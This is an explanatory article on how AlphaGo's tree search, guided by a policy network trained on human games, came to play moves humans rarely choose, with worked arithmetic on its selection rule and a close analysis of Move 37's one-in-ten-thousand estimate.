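# Search over human-imitation policy networks in Go, and the moves humans rarely play

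## Imitating human Go players, and the question of rare moves

AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one in March 2016. It chose moves by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network trained to predict human moves. Yet in the match it played Move 37, which DeepMind said a human would choose about once in ten thousand times.

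The case has become an example of how a search that starts from human-like proposals can find effective choices that humans almost never make. This matters for AI because some people expect systems trained on human text to propose human-like plans, which other humans could foresee and understand. People disagree about whether that still holds once a selection process picks the proposals most likely to succeed. Go is a good place to start studying the question because researchers can measure both how human-like a move is and how often a program wins.

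### The game and its size

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and then takes the group off the board. The game ends when both players pass, and the winner is whoever controls more points, by occupying or surrounding them.

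Go's rules are short, but the game has far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to check them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, which introduced AlphaGo, estimate about 250 legal moves a turn and about 150 moves a game, which gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences. The same calculation for chess, with 35 moves a turn and games of 80 moves, gives about 10^123. A machine that checked a billion billion sequences every second for the whole age of the universe would get through fewer than 10^36. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, use about 200 moves a turn and 300 turns, which would give even more sequences for Go.

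If a computer could follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game, it would play perfectly. It would work backwards from the finished games, assuming that each player always picks their best move, and so learn the true value of every move. Programmers call this minimax search. Chess programs do a shortened version, in which they look some moves ahead and score the resulting position, largely by counting pieces. In Go that shortcut failed for decades, because a player with fewer stones may well have the better position. As late as 2012, Gelly and colleagues wrote that the best known scoring rules judged Go positions at the level of a beginner.

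Besides stopping early, a program can save work by ignoring most of the legal moves, but it then risks missing important moves that are rarely played. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that generations of game programmers, himself included, learned to make sure that a search tried every move, because a move that looks harmless may hide a deep attack. A program that skips moves needs some idea of which ones are worth searching, and human games supply one.

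### Learning to predict human moves

A policy network is a neural network that takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. The simplest way to train one is by imitation. Researchers split records of human games into pairs of a position and the move the human played there. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) used 29.4 million such pairs from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. For each pair, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the human's move slightly more probable.

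The size of the adjustment depends on a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the human's move. The penalty is about 0.5 if that probability was 0.6, and about 6.9 if it was 0.001. Because the penalty is large when the network nearly rules out a move that people sometimes play, a trained network leaves a small probability on many points.

The network's output is the probability that a player like those in the records would choose each move. Strong players mostly play good moves, so these probabilities are related to move quality, but a common mistake gets a high probability and a brilliant move that nobody considers gets a low one. Almost every position after the opening is new, so the network estimates the probabilities from positions that look similar rather than from a count of games that reached the same position.

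How well the network plays also depends on which humans it imitates. Maddison and colleagues gave their network the rank of the player whose move it was predicting as an extra input, then had it imitate players of different ranks against a fixed opponent. (Amateur ranks in Go run from 30 kyu, a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan or, on some servers, 9 dan.) The network won 49.2% of games when imitating a 1-dan player and 67.9% when imitating a 9-dan player.

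In this invented example, a position has only five legal moves. The middle column below gives a policy network's output. The last column gives the mover's true chance of winning after each move, which the network is never given.

| Move | Probability of a human playing it | True chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 50% |
| B | 0.25 | 52% |
| C | 0.12 | 47% |
| D | 0.029 | 20% |
| E | 0.001 | 58% |

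A program that always plays the most likely human move plays A. A program that samples its move from the probabilities plays E about once in a thousand visits to this position. A program that could try all five moves and judge them accurately would play E every time. Moves like E, which have very low probability, are in the tail of the distribution. When a search uses an imitation-trained network's probabilities to guide which moves it examines, those probabilities are called its human prior.

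The table makes rare moves look better than they usually are. In a real position, perhaps two hundred or more of the legal moves have tiny probabilities, and nearly all of them are bad because they fill in the player's own territory or give stones away. This is why a human prior helps a search so much, and why a good move that humans rarely play is hard to find.

A low probability from a weak network is also poor evidence that humans avoid a move. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), the expert's move was sometimes missing from the network's forty most likely moves, though Clark and Storkey thought a human expert with forty guesses would practically always include it. The stronger network of Maddison and colleagues had the expert's move among its top ten 94% of the time. A program that considered only those ten would still have discarded the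 human's choice in about one position in seventeen, as well as any good moves outside the ten that no human would have played.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, made Go programs respectable before neural networks did. It gradually builds a tree of possible continuations, searching mostly the branches that have gone well so far. Gelly and colleagues divide the search into four phases, which the program repeats until time runs out.

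The program starts from the current position and moves down the tree it has already built, taking the move with the best score at each step. At the edge of the tree, it quickly plays the game to the end, choosing moves partly at random, which is called a roll-out. It then goes back up the path and adds one visit to the record of every move on it, plus one win if the game went well. Finally, it adds one new position to the tree. Each such pass is a simulation, and a program may run many thousands before it plays a stone.

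Averaging the results of many random games gives a useful estimate of a position, though a single game gives almost no information. The estimate improves as the search goes on, because the tree steers later simulations towards better moves for both sides.

The score that guides the descent combines the move's average result so far with an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with few visits and shrinks as visits increase. Without the bonus, the search might never return to a good move that lost its first few random games. In the example, E could easily lose its first two games through bad luck. The bonus would eventually send the search back to E, and its average would then rise above A's.

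Gelly and colleagues describe a version of the method, called UCT, that is certain to find the best move eventually if the bonus is large enough, so in principle no move is ruled out. They add that this may take a very long time. With about 250 moves available at every step, a program that tried each one thoroughly would spend most of its time on bad moves.

So programmers added human knowledge. MoGo, a leading program of the late 2000s, used a database of expert games to estimate how likely an expert was to play each move. It entered this estimate in the search tree as if it had already run some simulations through the move and won a share of them. Results from real simulations gradually outweighed these imaginary ones. Gelly and colleagues acknowledge that when such prior estimates mislead, the search favours the wrong moves and may leave the best move untried for many simulations. They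 found that, on average over many positions, the shortcuts helped much more than they hurt.

They found that MoGo played best with the exploration bonus set to zero, which complicates the view that the bonus is responsible for the discovery of unusual moves. They think this is probably because MoGo also credited a move with the results of simulations in which the same move came up later, so it kept gathering evidence even about neglected moves. AlphaGo instead made the size of the bonus depend on the human prior.

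### How far imitation had come by 2015

Before December 2014, programs that predicted experts' Go moves were right between about 25% and 41% of the time, and most of those that researchers tested as players did badly. That month, two groups showed that deeper networks could play better. Clark and Storkey's network predicted 44.4% of moves in games from KGS and 41.1% in a collection of professional games. Without look-ahead, it won 86% of games against GNU Go, an older program that did not use Monte Carlo search, and 12% against Fuego, a strong Monte Carlo program.

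Maddison and colleagues reached 55.2% accuracy with a larger network that also received the recent moves as input. Clark and Storkey had left these out, partly because they feared the network would learn to play near the last stone instead of reading the board. For comparison, one of Maddison's team, a 6-dan amateur, predicted moves from the same data and got about 52% right. Strong players disagree in nearly half of all positions, so no predictor could come close to 100%, and a probability distribution over moves describes human play better than a single predicted move.

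The network that predicted 55.2% of moves won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Monte Carlo program, when Pachi ran 100,000 roll-outs per move. It won 47.4% when Pachi ran 10,000. Silver and colleagues later cited 44.4% of moves predicted and 11% of games won as the earlier state of the art, but these figures come from different networks. Clark and Storkey did not test the 44.4% network against Pachi.

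Within a year, Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, raised the accuracy of predicting human moves by only about two percentage points, to 57%. But their best network, playing without search, won 72.6% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 roll-outs and held a rank of 3 dan against humans on KGS.

| Network, playing without search | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go | Wins against Pachi (100,000 roll-outs) |
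|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey | 44.4% | 86% | not played |
| Maddison and colleagues | 55.2% | 97.2% | 11.0% |
| Tian and Zhu | about 57% | 100% | 72.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The test games differ, the two Pachi results come from different versions of the program, and Tian and Zhu measured the 57% on networks trained on KGS games, while their strongest player learned from professional games. Still, a two-point gain in prediction accuracy accompanied a win rate more than six times as high. Part of the gain came from training the network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Tian and Zhu suggest that accuracy is such a poor guide to strength because a network may get most ordinary moves right but lose by missing the one or two that decide the game. If so, an average over all positions hides how well the network predicts the moves that matter most, including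 rare ones.

Without search, Tian and Zhu's network was poor in local fights, and Maddison and colleagues' network misjudged whether large groups of stones would live or die. Look-ahead search corrects that kind of error, and both groups added it. With 100,000 roll-outs per move, Maddison and colleagues' network beat the same network without search in 86.7% of games. Tian and Zhu got 84.8% with only 1,000 roll-outs, using a search that waited for the network's output before continuing. Their program combining the network and search reached 5 dan on KGS.

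These results show that search makes an imitator stronger, but not whether it does so by finding moves that humans rarely play. In the invented example, the program would win more games if search moved it from A to B or kept it from occasionally blundering into D, but neither change would take it outside the range of ordinary human choices. Win rates don't distinguish these improvements from the discovery of E. To distinguish them, one has to examine individual moves and know what probability the human prior gave them, how the search came to spend simulations on them, and whether they were good.

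## How AlphaGo searched with a network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues published enough of AlphaGo's design for a reader to follow how its search allocated simulations to each move. They describe the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, five months before the match with Lee Sedol.

That program had four trained components. Only three of them took part in choosing moves during a game.

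| Component | Training material | Use during a game |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy network | Moves by strong players on KGS | Supplies the human prior |
| Reinforcement-learned policy network | Results of games against earlier versions of itself | None, but it played the games that trained the value network |
| Value network | Results of 30 million self-play games | Estimates who will win from a position |
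| Roll-out policy | Human moves, described by small local patterns | Plays positions out to the end very quickly |

### The human prior

Like the earlier networks, the supervised network learned to imitate human moves ("supervised" means that each example comes with the right answer, here the human's move). Its data consisted of 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games between players of 6 to 9 dan, the same amount that Maddison and colleagues used. Silver and colleagues set aside one million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest in all eight rotations and reflections of the board.

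The network had 13 layers. Its input included the position of the stones, how many empty points bordered each group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder (a forced chase that can run across the whole board) would work. The program computed these facts from the rules and simple tactical reading, so the network did not have to learn them from examples.

The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of the human moves in the test positions, but AlphaGo used a smaller one, the match network, because it was faster. The match network predicted 55.4%. In the table below, "filters" are the pattern detectors in each layer. The win rates are against the match network, first with each network choosing moves alone and then with each one inside AlphaGo's search.

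| Policy network | Human moves predicted | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| 192 filters (match network) | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 filters, averaged over eight board orientations | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

A network that plays well alone is not necessarily a good prior for search. The smallest network lost nearly two games in three when it played alone, yet inside the search it did as well as the match network. The most accurate of the four networks was the best player without search but won only 5% of its games with it, because it took more than ten times as long over each position. Silver and colleagues give no error margins for these win rates, so 53% and 55% may be no different from 50%, but 5% is too low to be chance.

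Even the match network's first choice differed from the human's move in almost half of the positions. This matters less in a search, which can look at several moves. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economist's reading of game-playing programs, reports that the human's move was among the network's five most likely almost 90% of the time.

### A stronger policy from self-play

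The next stage of training changed the goal from predicting human moves to winning games. Silver and colleagues copied the supervised network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions.

The copy played complete games against an earlier version of itself, picked at random from a growing pool. After a win, training made each of the copy's moves slightly more probable in its position, and after a loss slightly less. Bad moves in won games also became more probable, but over many games good moves gained more because they appeared in wins more often. Training took one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs) and used 10,000 batches of 128 games, about 1.3 million in all.

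The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised network it had started from. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, at the same setting where Maddison and colleagues' human-imitation network had won 11%. Its probabilities no longer estimated which moves a human would play, because the second stage of training did not reward matching human moves.

### The value network and its random moves

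A value network takes a position and returns a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). A value of 0 means an even game, and 0.16 means a 58% chance of winning. The size of the win doesn't affect this number. For example, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by 50, a trade few human players would make.

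Silver and colleagues first used whole games from KGS to train a network to predict a game's result from a position. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on its training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained on only one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 and 0.234.

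The program produced each of those games in this order:

1. It picked a number U at random between 1 and 450.
2. The supervised network played the first U − 1 moves for both sides, sampling from its probabilities.
3. The program played one move at random, with every legal move equally likely.
4. The reinforcement-learned network played the rest of the game for both sides.
5. The program kept the position that arose right after the random move, together with the result of the game.

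Every position that trained the value network therefore came directly after a randomly chosen move. In the invented five-move position of the previous section, the random step would have picked E, the strong move that humans play once in a thousand times, as often as A, the human favourite. An evaluator trained only on positions from human games would have had little basis for judging the board after a move like E. AlphaGo's evaluator had trained on millions of positions that followed moves as unusual as E.

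Most random moves in Go are bad, so most of those positions trained the value network on the results of blunders, and only a few trained it on good moves that people overlook. The reinforcement-learned network finished each game, so if a strange move works only because of a follow-up that this network would rarely find, the recorded result understates the move's value. Silver and colleagues say they wanted more diverse positions, but they report no comparison with a value network trained without the random move, so how much it helped is unknown.

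### Fast roll-outs

AlphaGo also kept the older method of judging a position by playing the game out to the end. The policy network needed about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, too slow for games that might run another two hundred moves. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a simple predictor on 8 million positions from Tygem, another Go server. It looked only at small patterns of stones around the candidate move and the previous move. It chose a move in 2 microseconds but predicted only 24.2% of human moves.

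On positions from human games, the value network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 fast roll-outs at every stage of the game. It came close to the accuracy of 100 roll-outs played by the reinforcement-learned network while using 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo nevertheless gave the value network and the fast roll-outs equal weight, because the mixture played better than either one alone.

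### The selection rule

AlphaGo's simulations moved down the tree as in earlier programs, but with a new score for choosing each move:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- s is the position, and a is the move under consideration.
- Q(s, a) is the average result so far of the simulations that went through the move, on the scale from −1 to +1. Half of its weight comes from the value network and half from roll-outs.
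- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the supervised network gave the move.
- N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move so far.
- Σ N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search explores. Its published value is 5.

Everything after Q is the exploration bonus. It is proportional to the prior, so a move humans play 60% of the time starts with a bonus 600 times that of a move they play 0.1% of the time. Dividing by 1 + N shrinks a move's bonus as the search visits it, and the square root makes the bonus grow slowly while the search visits other moves. The pull towards human moves is strong at first and fades as results accumulate, much as it would under a penalty for departing from human play.

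AlphaGo's search tree stored an entry for every legal move, whereas earlier programs often kept only the most likely ones, so an unlikely move stayed available if the search ran long enough. AlphaGo also dropped MoGo's rule of crediting a move with simulations in which it was played later, because the rule did not seem to help when the policy network was good.

Silver and colleagues list four other settings, including a mixing parameter of 0.5, which weights the value network and roll-outs equally, and an expansion threshold of 40. The threshold is the number of visits a move needs before the position after it joins the tree and gets its own priors, although the program adjusted this number to keep its GPUs supplied with positions. Until then, the estimate for a rare move comes from one value network evaluation and some fast roll-outs, with no proper search of the opponent's replies.

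A third setting, the virtual loss of 3, steered the 40 parallel search threads toward different moves. While one thread was working through a move, the program recorded three imaginary losses for that move, so the other threads were less likely to choose it.

The last setting, the softmax parameter of 0.67, matters most for rare moves, but the paper describes it ambiguously. A softmax turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. Silver and colleagues call 0.67 a temperature, and dividing the raw outputs by a temperature below 1 makes likely moves more probable and rare moves less probable. But they write it as an exponent on the probabilities, and an exponent below 1 does the opposite. In the invented position, E's prior of 0.001 becomes about 0.007 if 0.67 is an exponent and about 0.00005 if it is a temperature in the usual sense. The search's bonus for trying the move would be more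 than a hundred times larger with the exponent.

### Four simulations by hand

The invented position shows how the rule behaves. Its priors are the human probabilities given earlier, from 0.60 for A down to 0.001 for E. The moves' true values, on the scale from −1 to +1, are 0 for A, 0.04 for B, −0.06 for C, −0.60 for D and 0.16 for E.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that one simulation runs at a time and every evaluation returns the true value, and it leaves out the softmax parameter. A move without visits has no average yet, so its Q is set to 0 as a stand-in. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the search in AlphaGo Zero, a later program that DeepMind trained without human games, also uses 0 for unvisited moves.

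Before the first simulation there are no visits at all, so the square root is zero and all five scores are tied. Let the tie go to the likeliest move, A. These are the scores at each step:

| Move | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 | Simulation 3 | Simulation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.500 | 1.414 | 1.732 |
| B | 0 | 1.250 | 1.768 | 1.123 |
| C | 0 | 0.600 | 0.849 | 1.039 |
| D | 0 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.251 |
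| E | 0 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Move taken | A | A | B | A |

At simulation 2, A has the only visit, so its score is 0 + 5 × 0.60 × √1 / 2 = 1.5. B has no visits and scores 5 × 0.25 × √1 / 1 = 1.25, so the search takes A again. At simulation 3, A's bonus has dropped to 5 × 0.60 × √2 / 3 = 1.414, while B's has risen to 5 × 0.25 × √2 = 1.768, so the search tries B. It finds a value of 0.04, slightly better than A's. At simulation 4, the search returns to A, because B's advantage in value is small compared with the bonuses and the visit to B has doubled the divisor in its bonus.

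At this early stage, the search depends almost entirely on the human prior. If AlphaGo had to move now, it would play A, because it plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues prefer visits to the highest average because an average over few simulations can be high by luck. In the match version, the search ran longer when the most-visited move didn't have the highest average.

E's score is 0.005 times the square root of the total number of visits, so it grows while the bonuses of the popular moves shrink. E gets its first visit after roughly 1,000 simulations, when A has about 600 visits and B about 330. That visit gives E a value of 0.16, well above the other moves' averages, so E then gets a large share of the simulations. After about 2,600 simulations, E has the most visits, so the program would play it.

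AlphaGo was fast enough for that. Its roll-outs ran at about 1,000 a second on each processor thread when the board was empty, so 40 threads could run roughly 200,000 in five seconds. Under the same rule, the search takes longer to try a move with a still smaller prior, such as Move 37. It also takes longer to try a move several turns ahead, because only some of the simulations reach the position where that move is possible.

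The wait also depends on the stand-in value for moves without visits. Suppose the player is ahead, so that every move's chance of winning is 15 percentage points higher (65% for A, 73% for E). A stand-in value of 0 now means treating untried moves as if they lose the lead, and E's first visit comes after about 5,700 simulations instead of 1,000. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with the same kind of selection rule, instead gives untried moves a separate "first-play-urgency" value. Silver and colleagues set the visit counts and totals of AlphaGo's new entries to zero but do not give the stand-in value, so nobody can work out exactly how long a rare move waited in the 2015 program.

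*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) makes the general point that a search can find strong sequences far from the policy that guides it. In the invented position, the search finds E because the evaluator rates it highly at once. If the evaluator had put E at 45%, the search would have returned to it only occasionally and kept playing one of the ordinary moves. The prior determines how soon the search first tries a rare move, but how often it returns to that move then depends mainly on the evaluator's estimate.

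### Why the weaker network guided the search

DeepMind trained two policy networks for AlphaGo, one on human games and one by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning network won four out of five games against the network trained on human games, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when the latter guided its search.

The paper's explanation is that humans consider a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning aims at the single best one. Putting nearly all the probability on one good move is ideal for a program that plays without search, but in a search it leaves the other moves with almost no bonus. If a network gave B a probability of 0.98 in the invented position, the search would spend most of its early simulations confirming that B is decent and would be slow to reach anything else. Human players disagree and differ in style, so a network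 trained on their games gives the search more moves to test.

The explanation is plausible, but Silver and colleagues offer it as a presumption. They give no win rate for the comparison and report no experiment that separates diversity from other differences between the networks. One such experiment would flatten the probabilities of the reinforcement-learned network until they were as spread out as those of the network trained on human games, then repeat the comparison. If that closed the gap, diversity would be the likely cause; otherwise, something more specific to human choices would have to explain it.

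The value network, by contrast, worked better when it was based on the stronger reinforcement-learning network. Silver and colleagues also trained one on games in which the supervised network played both sides, and AlphaGo did worse with it. The best version they found therefore used a network trained on human games to propose moves and one trained on self-play to evaluate positions. AlphaGo was human-like in the moves it proposed, but nothing tied its evaluations to what a human would think of a position.

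### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by removing it. They ran a tournament between variants of AlphaGo, each with five seconds a move on one machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, and computed Elo ratings from the results. A player with a lead of 230 Elo points is expected to win about 79% of games.

| Variant | Source of priors | Judges positions by | Elo |
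|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Policy network | Value network and roll-outs | 2890 |
| Without the value network | Policy network | Roll-outs | 2416 |
| Without roll-outs | Policy network | Value network | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | Simple pattern-based policy | Value network and roll-outs | 2077 |
| Value network only | Simple pattern-based policy | Value network | 1655 |
| Policy network without search | Policy network | Does not judge positions | 1517 |
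| Roll-outs only | Simple pattern-based policy | Roll-outs | 1457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, more than removing either of its ways of judging positions. Removing the search and having the policy network play alone lowered it by 1,373 points. The amount of search also mattered. On the same machine, a version limited to one thread instead of 40 was rated 2203.

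The variant without the policy network still needed priors, and it took them from a predictor similar to the roll-out policy but with more patterns. Silver and colleagues had fitted the roll-out policy to human games, and the description suggests that they trained this predictor the same way. If so, the 813 points measure the difference between a good human prior and a crude one, not the value of human knowledge against none. The experiment had no variant that gave all legal moves equal priors, and none that used the reinforcement-learned network as the prior.

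The ratings are also less exact than they look. The variant without the policy network was rated 560 points above the policy network without search, which implies that the policy network should win about 4% of their games. It actually won 48%, with a margin of error from 33% to 65%. An Elo rating uses one number to describe a program's strength against every opponent, and that plainly did not work for these two. The comparisons with the full program are more reliable, since it beat every other variant in at least 95% of their games.

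The full program also won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, including the strongest commercial ones. A larger version, running on many machines with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs, beat the single-machine version in 77% of games. DeepMind used this larger version in its first match against a professional.

### The match against Fan Hui

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played five formal games against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. AlphaGo won all five, four by resignation and one by 2.5 points. Each player had an hour, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and many people had expected that to take another ten years.

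Each day AlphaGo and Fan Hui also played an informal game, with only the three periods of 30 seconds for thinking time. Fan Hui won two of these, so AlphaGo won 8–2 over all ten games. According to Scientific American, he was not among the top 300 players in the world, and no amount of training would have enabled him to beat someone like Lee Sedol. The match showed that AlphaGo could beat a professional, but not how it would do against the best players.

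During the match, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did against Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Silver and colleagues say it compensated by using its policy network to select positions more intelligently and its value network to evaluate them more precisely, an approach they suggest is closer to how humans play. Fan Hui, its opponent, said that if nobody had told him, he might have thought he was playing a real person, a little strange but very strong. Silver and colleagues did not report which of AlphaGo's moves had low priors, so it is unclear from the games how often its search chose moves that humans rarely play.

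According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in March 2016 had larger networks than the October 2015 version, and they had trained for longer. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played using search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated that step several times, so each new value network learned from the play of a stronger program. They rate the March version at 3739 and the October version at 3144, which implies that the March version would win about 97% of games between the two. In their list of changes, they do not mention whether the new training games still contained a random move.

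## Move 37 and the one-in-ten-thousand figure

### The second game in Seoul

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played the second game of their match on 10 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo won the first. AlphaGo played Black, so it moved first. Each player had two hours, then three 60-second overtime periods. After 36 moves there were stones in all four corners, and Lee had just played a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo played Move 37 on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one step closer to the centre.

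Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone down towards the edge, so the opponent usually gets territory there while the attacker gets stones that face the centre. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line, where they give away little territory. A shoulder hit against a stone on the fourth line gives away an extra row of points, which conventional teaching considered too much.

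According to an answer in the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37*, Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, put the stone on his demonstration board during the English-language broadcast and then moved it somewhere else, because he assumed the move had been relayed incorrectly. An online exhibition by the Barbican Centre, a London arts venue, quotes a commentator who checked his screens for an error and then said, "I think we're seeing an original move". Redmond later called the move creative and unique, and An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called it rare and intriguing.

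Lee thought about his reply for 12 to 15 minutes, depending on the account, which was at least a tenth of his two hours. He played right beside the new stone. AlphaGo extended towards the centre, Lee added another stone nearby, and AlphaGo then moved to the lower left of the board. Lee resigned after move 211. He said afterwards that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game and that he had never felt he was leading. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until this move convinced him that it was creative.

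### Where the figure came from

AlphaGo's policy network estimated how likely a human was to play each move, and its estimate for Move 37 was one in ten thousand. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, gave the figure to the magazine Wired during the match. Wired reported from Seoul, in an article that a blog republished as *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), that the machine "knew" the move would make no sense to humans and played it anyway, where "knew" refers to the network's estimate.

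Later versions of the statement are vaguer about this. After the match, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Google's blog that "based on our data" the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, which could suggest that someone had counted games. Fan Hui was more exact in the Barbican Centre's exhibition, where he attributed the figure to "AlphaGo's calculations". DeepMind's own page now gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", without mentioning humans. Read literally, that is misleading, because the probability of a human choosing the move is different from the probability of AlphaGo choosing it.

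A count of games could not have produced the number, because the position after 36 moves had almost certainly never occurred before.

### What the figure measures

The one-in-ten-thousand figure is a prediction by a policy network. The version of the network that Silver and colleagues published was trained on games between strong players on the KGS server. Most of these players were amateurs, and 35.4% of the games were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. The figure therefore describes strong online players better than it describes Lee's professional rivals, who might have been more or less likely to consider the move. Fan Hui, a professional, said that no experienced player would ever have played it.

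Checking the estimate directly would have required showing the position to tens of thousands of strong players who had never seen the game. Researchers could more easily check it indirectly by taking human games that the network had not trained on, collecting every move to which it gave a probability of about 0.0001, and counting how often the humans played those moves. If the humans played them about once in ten thousand times, the network's low probabilities would be reliable on average, even if the one for Move 37 was wrong. Silver and colleagues had a million test positions available for this, but they report how often the network's first choice matched the human's, which is little evidence of how well it estimates the probability of unlikely moves.

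The figure is probably also rounded. Google's post gives the same chance for Move 78, Lee's winning move in game 4, and the network is unlikely to have given both moves exactly the same probability.

The network's one-in-ten-thousand probability that a human would play Move 37 was roughly one-thirtieth of the probability of choosing it at random. With 36 stones on the board, there were 325 empty points, nearly all of them legal moves, so a random choice would land on Move 37 about once in 325 tries.

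But most moves in most positions are less likely than that, because human choices concentrate on a few points. The network of Maddison and colleagues ranked the human's move among its ten most likely in 94% of positions. If AlphaGo's network was about as good and this position was typical, the other 315 moves shared the remaining 6% of the probability, or about one in 5,000 each on average. Move 37's one in 10,000 was half that average, and the network probably gave about the same probability to many other moves on the board that looked pointless.

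This also means that people often play moves that are individually very unlikely. Suppose each position has a hundred moves with a probability of one in ten thousand each. Together they have a probability of one in a hundred, so the two players would make such a move once or twice in a game of 150 moves. Most of these would be mistakes, so it is unusual for strong amateurs to play a good move as improbable as Move 37.

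### The version that played Lee

The published settings are all for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. In its later paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind described the version that played Lee as similar in most respects and listed the main differences. The Lee version's networks were larger, each with 12 convolutional layers of 256 filters, compared with 192 filters in the 2015 match network. It also ran on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which let it evaluate positions faster.

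None of the listed differences concerns the policy network's training games. The network presumably still imitated humans, and the statements by Silver and Hassabis only make sense if it did. The description does not specify whether the training data were still only the KGS games or whether DeepMind had added games by professionals, and it omits the exploration constant c and the 0.67 softmax setting. The calculations below use the October 2015 values, so they show how a search of this kind would treat a move as rare as Move 37, but they may be some way off for the program that played it.

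### How long before the search tries the move

In AlphaGo's selection rule, a move that the search has not yet visited has a score made up of its stand-in value and its exploration bonus. Take the stand-in value to be 0, as in the earlier example. With a prior of 0.0001 and c = 5, the score of Move 37 after N simulations is then

5 × 0.0001 × √N = 0.0005 × √N

The search first tries the move when this score overtakes the scores of the moves it already favours. If the best of those has an average result of 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1 (a 55% chance of winning), and we ignore its remaining bonus, then 0.0005 × √N has to reach 0.1. This happens when √N reaches 200, after about 40,000 simulations. Including the remaining bonuses delays the first visit, but never beyond about 58,000 simulations, which is the figure if all the other moves are as good as the best one.

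The single-machine program of 2015 could run 40,000 simulations in about a second at the roll-out speed Silver and colleagues give. AlphaGo also searched during its opponent's turns and kept the part of the tree that was still relevant after each move, so some of the simulations might have run before Lee played move 36.

The number of simulations before the search first tries Move 37 depends strongly on the assumptions, because it grows with the square of the best move's value. If that value is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the search first tries Move 37 after 160,000 simulations. Halving c has the same effect. If the program instead gave untried moves the same value as the best move, the search would divide its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. A move with a prior of one in ten thousand would then get its first visit after about 10,000 simulations, whatever the value of c.

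The biggest uncertainty is whether the 0.67 setting from the previous section is an exponent, which would make rare moves more probable, or a divisor of the network's raw outputs, which would make them less probable.

| Treatment of the network's 0.0001 | Prior used in the search | First visit after about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 is an exponent | 0.0021 | 90 simulations |
| No adjustment | 0.0001 | 40,000 simulations |
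| 0.67 divides the raw outputs | 0.0000011 | 350 million simulations |

These numbers leave out normalization. After either adjustment, the move probabilities no longer add up to 1, so a program would normally divide each by their sum. In the invented five-move position, the sum is 1.45 with the exponent and 0.64 with the division. Normalizing would change 90 simulations to about 190, and 350 million to about 140 million. A real position has hundreds of unlikely moves, so the sums would be different, but not by nearly enough to close the gap between the two readings.

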